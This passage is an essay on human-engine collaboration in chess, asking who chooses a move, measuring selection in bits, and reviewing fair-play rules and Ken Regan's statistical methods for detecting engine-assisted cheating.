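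One could object that both kinds of learning are borrowed. The memorized move comes from somewhere else, and the player wouldn't have the preference either if a program hadn't shown that it wins games. On this view, a grandmaster who explains an engine's idea well is still presenting work that isn't their own, and one who can apply the idea in new positions has only borrowed more of it.

Very few chess players would have any moves of their own if moves found by someone else didn't count. Other people had worked out the early moves of Kramnik and Leko's opening over decades, and seconds find novelties for the players who employ them. If one of Kramnik's seconds had found 22.axb5 without a computer, Kramnik would still have been playing somebody else's idea, and he would still have lost. Human preparation could fail in the same way. When Marshall surprised Capablanca with his gambit in 1918,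 Capablanca found the defense at the board and won.

The reply works well for where a move comes from, but less well for how players learn. A second can usually explain why a move is good, and the player can argue, ask what happens if Black does something else, and find out whether the second has actually checked the move. An engine gives a score and a line, and the player has to think of the questions. Many people learned their openings from books without asking questions either, so the difference is in how much help the learner gets, and a determined player can make up for it. When Speelman watches games online, for example, he turns the engine on for about a second to get the evaluation, then switches it off and tries to work out the reason himself.

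## If the player sets the aim and the engine finds the move, who has chosen?

Speelman can switch the engine off and look for the reason because he is only watching. A player who has to move, with the engine still running, can play its top move without looking for the reason. People give three different answers when asked who chose that move.

One answer is that the player chooses. The engine doesn't want anything, and it produces no moves until someone switches it on. A person entered the tournament, wants to win it, decided which position to analyze and for how long, and could have played a different move. Similarly, a manager may take advice from an expert who knows far more, but the manager still decides and bears the consequences. Edwards came close to this view when he insisted that the best computers had not simply prevailed. The ICCF includes it in its rules, under which "players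 must decide their own moves", although they may consult engines first.

Another answer is that the engine chooses. Being able to refuse a move means little if the player would never have grounds to refuse one. A short program that copied the engine's first choice to the server would produce the same game as a person who approves every first choice. Wanting to win doesn't make the move the person's choice, because they would have wanted to win just as much if the engine had shown a different move. Morrow's phrase "parroting the engine" fits this view, as does the Random Posts blogger's complaint about watching one engine play another.

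The third answer is that the player still makes choices, but not the choice of moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that as engines improve, the useful human contribution shifts to setting objectives, selecting and coordinating tools, interpreting results and handling exceptions. They use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the line between tasks where a person still adds something and tasks the engine does at least as well alone. In chess, the player would still add something by choosing the opening, the engines, how much risk to take and which lines to search. The tournament results that Krakowski and colleagues analyzed fit this fairly well. On this view, the engine may have picked move 30, but an earlier decision by the player did more to shape the game.

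These answers lead to different predictions about what happens if someone else takes over with the same engine. If the player chooses the moves, the replacement should often play a different move in the same position. If the engine chooses, the replacement should play the same move. If the choice has moved elsewhere, the replacement should also play the same move in the same position, but reach different positions in their own games.

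### A novice, a correspondence player and a team

A novice who knows the rules and always plays the engine's top line makes only one decision, which is to follow the engine. It is a good decision, but it covers the whole game in advance, so it gives no reason to play a rook move on move 14 instead of a pawn move. The engine chooses the individual moves. A second novice with the same habit would play the same ones, apart from differences caused by the computer or by stopping the search at another moment.

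There are small exceptions. If the engine's top line is checkmate in one, the novice can see that it is checkmate and would object if it weren't. The novice may also have picked the engine, but if they downloaded the free one that everybody recommends, most people in their place would have done the same.

Edwards's game against Osipov is much stronger evidence that the player chose the moves, because the engine often scored a dozen or more as equal and another player in Edwards's place would very likely have picked different ones. The engine still ruled out losing moves, since Edwards would not have played a move that it showed to be losing, but it didn't choose among the moves that remained.

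His games with Black in the same final look different. A replacement who sat down in the middle of one of his long forcing lines would probably have played nearly the same moves, but might never have chosen to enter that line. So he chose his moves in one game and little more than the opening in others. There seems to be no single answer that covers a player, or even a whole game.

It is harder to say who chooses when a team arbitrates between engines. Suppose two engines agree on 34 of a game's 40 moves and the team always plays the agreed move. On the other six, the team might apply a fixed rule, such as trusting engine A in endgames and engine B everywhere else. Like the Random Posts blogger's rule, this leaves the team nothing to decide during the game, and the person who wrote the rule made the choice beforehand.

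But the team could also look at each disagreement separately. ZackS's two players thought they knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. "Engine B overrates attacks like this one" is a reason about the engine, but it passes the own-reason test because it also bears on the move: it would lead the team to reject B's suggestion here but not in a quiet endgame. The team could still be wrong, and Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations suggest that arbitration stops helping when one partner is much stronger than the other.

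### What does wanting to win settle?

The laws of chess define a win, but the player decides how badly they need one, and sometimes that decision is enough to determine the move. Here are two invented moves with the chances of each result.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.525 |
| B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 0.475 |

An engine that ranks moves by average score puts A first. A player who needs only a draw also wants A, which avoids defeat 95% of the time, compared with 70% for B. A player who must win the last game to take the title wants B. In that case the player's aim determines the choice, even if an engine calculated every number in the table.

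A player's aim usually doesn't single out one move. Under the rules, a move can only be winning, drawing or losing, so when several moves all draw, the aim of winning doesn't rank them unless the player also considers who the opponent is.

The engine ranks the moves on the screen by its own scores. Stockfish's scale reflects its results against itself, so a player who takes the highest-scoring move is choosing the one with the best prospects in a game between two copies of Stockfish. Hardly any players start a game with that aim, but they adopt it by using the ranking. The developers had good reasons for it, but those reasons were unrelated to this player's opponent.

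A player's opponent also wants to win and may be running the same program, which weakens the argument that wanting to win makes the player the one who chooses. An aim helps to choose a move only when it is more specific than winning, like Edwards's wish for a blocked position against Osipov or for a safe draw with Black.

### Counting the selection in bits

One can measure how much of the selecting each side does. A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of $N$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. With 35 legal moves, that is about 5.1 bits. If the engine narrows them to three and the player picks one of those, the total splits like this:

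$$\log_2 35 = \log_2 \frac{35}{3} + \log_2 3 \approx 3.5 + 1.6$$

The engine supplies about 3.5 bits of information and the player about 1.6. A player who always takes the engine's first line supplies none, because anyone who can see the screen can predict the move.

Most players fall somewhere in between. If $q_i$ is the share of the time that a player takes line $i$, the average number of bits they supply per move is

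$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

A player who chooses the engine's first line 90% of the time and each of the other two lines 5% of the time contributes about 0.57 bits of information per move.

The split depends heavily on who narrows the moves first. If the player proposes three moves from experience and the engine picks the best of them, the player supplies 3.5 bits and the engine 1.6, even if they end up with the same move. The measure also credits the engine for ruling out moves that nobody would have played. Suppose a club player would dismiss 29 of the 35 moves at a glance. The engine then only narrows six moves to three, which supplies one bit, and the player supplies the other 4.1.

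Rolling a die to pick among the three lines also supplies 1.6 bits, so the measure can't distinguish a reasoned choice from a random one. It also doesn't reflect how much the choice matters. Choosing a winning move over a drawing one gains half a point but counts as only 1 bit, less than the 1.6 bits for choosing among three moves that all draw, where the choice doesn't affect the result.

### What is one hint worth?

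In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) tested how much a few moves from a much stronger engine can change a game. Two equally strong engines played each other, and a third, stronger engine replaced some of White's moves.

| Replaced moves | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One, at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One, at a well-chosen moment | 0.656 |
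| Two, at well-chosen moments | 0.762 |
| Three, at well-chosen moments | 0.838 |

A random hint and a well-timed hint each select one move, so by the measure above they carry about the same amount of information. But the random hint added almost nothing, while the well-timed one added nearly 0.15 points a game (about 105 Elo points by the usual formula), which was more than five random hints added.

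The chess experts Keren consulted, including grandmasters, found the scores surprisingly high. The gain would probably be smaller for human players. Keren found that people score about 0.08 points less than engines from equally good positions, because they miscalculate, run short of time or handle the endgame badly.

Strong players had already noticed how much difference a little help can make. Before León, Kasparov remarked on a single move, 20.g4, in one of his games. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Cheating at Chess* gives a second-hand version of the story, in which Kasparov hesitated between 20.g4 and another move, played the other and drew, then learned from an engine that 20.g4 would have won. If the story is accurate, being told which of the two moves to play would have gained him half a point. Michigan Public (2022) quotes grandmaster Maurice Ashley as saying that players don't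 always need a device to gain an unfair edge. He knew of a coach who had arranged a code with a player.

A strong player may not need to be told the move. In Poulidis and colleagues' experiment, experts got most of the benefit from a warning alone. A player who gets only a warning still has to find the move and can give a reason for it. But without the warning they might have played something else, so the helper can affect the result without choosing the move.

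The same reasoning favors the human in a centaur. A player who accepts the engine's first choice 39 times and overrides it once has done very little of the selecting, but that override may decide the game if it is as well timed as Keren's best hints.

### Whose move is it under the rules?

Chess organizations have to answer this question because they must score the game. For games at the board, FIDE's *Article 11* forbids players to use notes, sources of information or advice, or to analyze on another board during play. FIDE's fair-play rules, *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024), count deliberate use of an electronic device or another source of advice during a game as cheating.

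This FIDE rule makes more sense as protection for a contest in what people can do at the board without help, wherever they learned to do it, than as a ruling that an engine's move is not the player's own. A player who reads from their own handwritten analysis breaks the rule even if every idea in it was theirs, while one who plays twenty moves of Stockfish's analysis from memory does not. A player with an unapproved phone in their pocket normally loses the game even if they never looked at it.

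ICCF instead lets its players consult engines and any other publicly available source, but they may not discuss a game in progress with another person, except with teammates in a team event. A player may therefore copy a move from an engine that could easily beat the world champion, but may not ask a friend for advice. An earlier ICCF code of conduct also objected to "mirror games", in which a player passes each of two opponents' moves on to the other, so that the opponents are playing each other. ICCF lets a novice always play the engine's top line, although that novice selects as few moves as the player in the middle of a mirror game.

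Even an accident counts as the player's move. The opponent who entered the wrong move against Edwards in the world final never meant to play it, and presumably no engine had recommended it, but he still lost the game. ICCF's rule that players decide their own moves therefore settles who is responsible for a move, but it isn't evidence that the player had a reason for it.

The Internet Chess Club's *Fair Play and Community Policy* includes "All chess moves must be your own" in its rules about honest play, almost the same wording as ICCF's. Lichess' *Fair Play* bans engines in every game but lets correspondence players use books and opening databases. Many moves in these databases come from players who prepared with engines, so a Lichess correspondence player can legally copy an engine's move from a game someone else has played.

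One could also judge moves only by their quality, not their source. Chess Daily News' *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* discusses a set of games in which the players' moves scored exceptionally well, largely because they had prepared with computers. If only the quality of the moves matters, "regardless of where they came from", these games were the peak of human chess. This is a reasonable way to rank games, but it can't distinguish a player who understood the moves from one who had only memorized them.

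### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

Unless someone finds a device, evidence of cheating usually comes from the moves. During the 2006 world championship match, Topalov's team accused Kramnik of consulting an engine, and Kramnik forfeited a game in protest. Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, then published figures for how often Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the engine Fritz 9.

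According to Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, this drew Kenneth Regan into the subject. Regan thought no valid test existed yet. Danailov's figures didn't show how long Fritz had run on each move or how many of Kramnik's moves were so obvious that anyone would have matched the engine.

Regan's own method treats each position as a multiple-choice question in which every legal move earns some credit. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, a 2024 set of his slides, describes the credits as probabilities that depend on the values strong engines give the moves. If three moves are nearly equal, each gets about 30%. The model also accounts for how well players of a given rating notice small differences between moves and how reliably they avoid blunders. It then compares the player's moves with those expected at that rating.

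A simplified version uses only matches with the engine's first choice. If $p_i$ is the chance that an honest player of this rating would match in position $i$, and the player matched $m$ times, then

$$z = \frac{m - \sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

Suppose an honest player has a 50% chance of a match in each of 200 positions. That player would average 100 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so 136 matches would give a z-score of about 5.09. Regan found the same score, with his full method, for Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated barely 2200 who had beaten four grandmasters in one tournament. An honest player would reach that score less than once in five million attempts. Ivanov refused to let officials search him, and the Bulgarian federation suspended him for four months.

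Regan's full method also gives high credit for the engine's second or third choice when it is nearly as good as the first, so sometimes playing those moves doesn't clear a player. Choosing at random among the engine's top three lines would supply 1.6 bits a move, but the play would still be far too good for a weak player.

This is, in effect, a version of the replacement test. It estimates whether other people with the same rating, playing without an engine, would have chosen moves like these. It can't show why the player chose them, and legal preparation can produce the same pattern as cheating. In 2013 Anand beat Levon Aronian with moves that Datta, in *Chess (#1152)*, describes as a perfect match with the engine's. Anand had studied the line with a computer, remembered that it was winning and calculated the finish himself. Datta suggests that people might have accused a 2300-rated player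 of cheating for making the same moves.

It is not that rare for elite players to match an engine closely in a single game. According to ChessBase's *Let's Check*, Wesley So matched engines 100% of the time in one game against Nepomniachtchi but did not pass 80% in any other game. Aronian passed 90% three times, and in one of those games his opponent, Caruana, scored even higher.

Testing large numbers of players also produces false positives. An honest player has about a 0.135% chance of a z-score of 3 or more, so among 1,000 honest players in a tournament, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 74%. Regan therefore proposed that statistics should be enough on their own only when the z-score is above 5, or after several slightly lower results. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes FIDE's system as having two stages, a "screening" and a "full test".

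The arbiter David Hater complained in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the Chess World* that FIDE requires a 99.998% probability that the player cheated. If that number comes from a z-score, it actually means that only one honest player in 50,000 would look so suspicious. The test would flag two out of 100,000 honest players. If it also caught ten cheats, 10 of the 12 flagged players, or about 83%, would have cheated.

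Like counting bits, the test doesn't measure how much a hint mattered. In the simplified example, one hint adds at most one match and raises the z-score by about 0.14, though it may have decided the game. Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022) calls catching cheaters a "wicked problem" for statisticians. The article appeared after Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann and came to suspect him of cheating. Chess.com then published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Niemann had admitted to cheating in the past but disputed the more recent allegations. *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024) notes that Regan found no evidence of cheating at the board but largely endorsed the report on the online games. Niemann and Chess.com settled their legal dispute in 2023, and the site let him play again.

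FIDE has also begun to punish players for accusations they can't support. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The federation found that he had repeatedly made unsubstantiated allegations of cheating, according to *Chess federation suspends Kramnik for public cheating allegations against Daniel Naroditsky* (Williams, 2026). Danailov had used unsound statistics against Kramnik twenty years earlier. Kramnik could still appeal the ban.

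### Does any of this apply to other work?

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards predicts that accountants, doctors, artists, lawyers and even taxi drivers will see their professions come under stress within a decade. Cowen was more hopeful in 2013. According to Goldowsky, he argued from the success of freestyle teams that high-performing teams of people and computers would make up the future economy. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, Sam Kahn accepts that engines have raised the level of play but thinks they have taken the fun out of chess, and he expects the same in the arts. All three reason from chess, which is unusual because it has a fixed aim and every game has an exact result. That is why people could notice within a few years that the centaurs' advantage was shrinking. A lawyer and a client may disagree about what a good settlement is, and they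 never find out how the case would have gone with different advice. Deciding what to aim for is therefore a bigger part of a lawyer's job than of a chess player's, which should leave the person more to do. But it is harder to tell whether the person's decisions are better than the machine's, so a lawyer could merely approve the machine's advice for a long time without anyone noticing.
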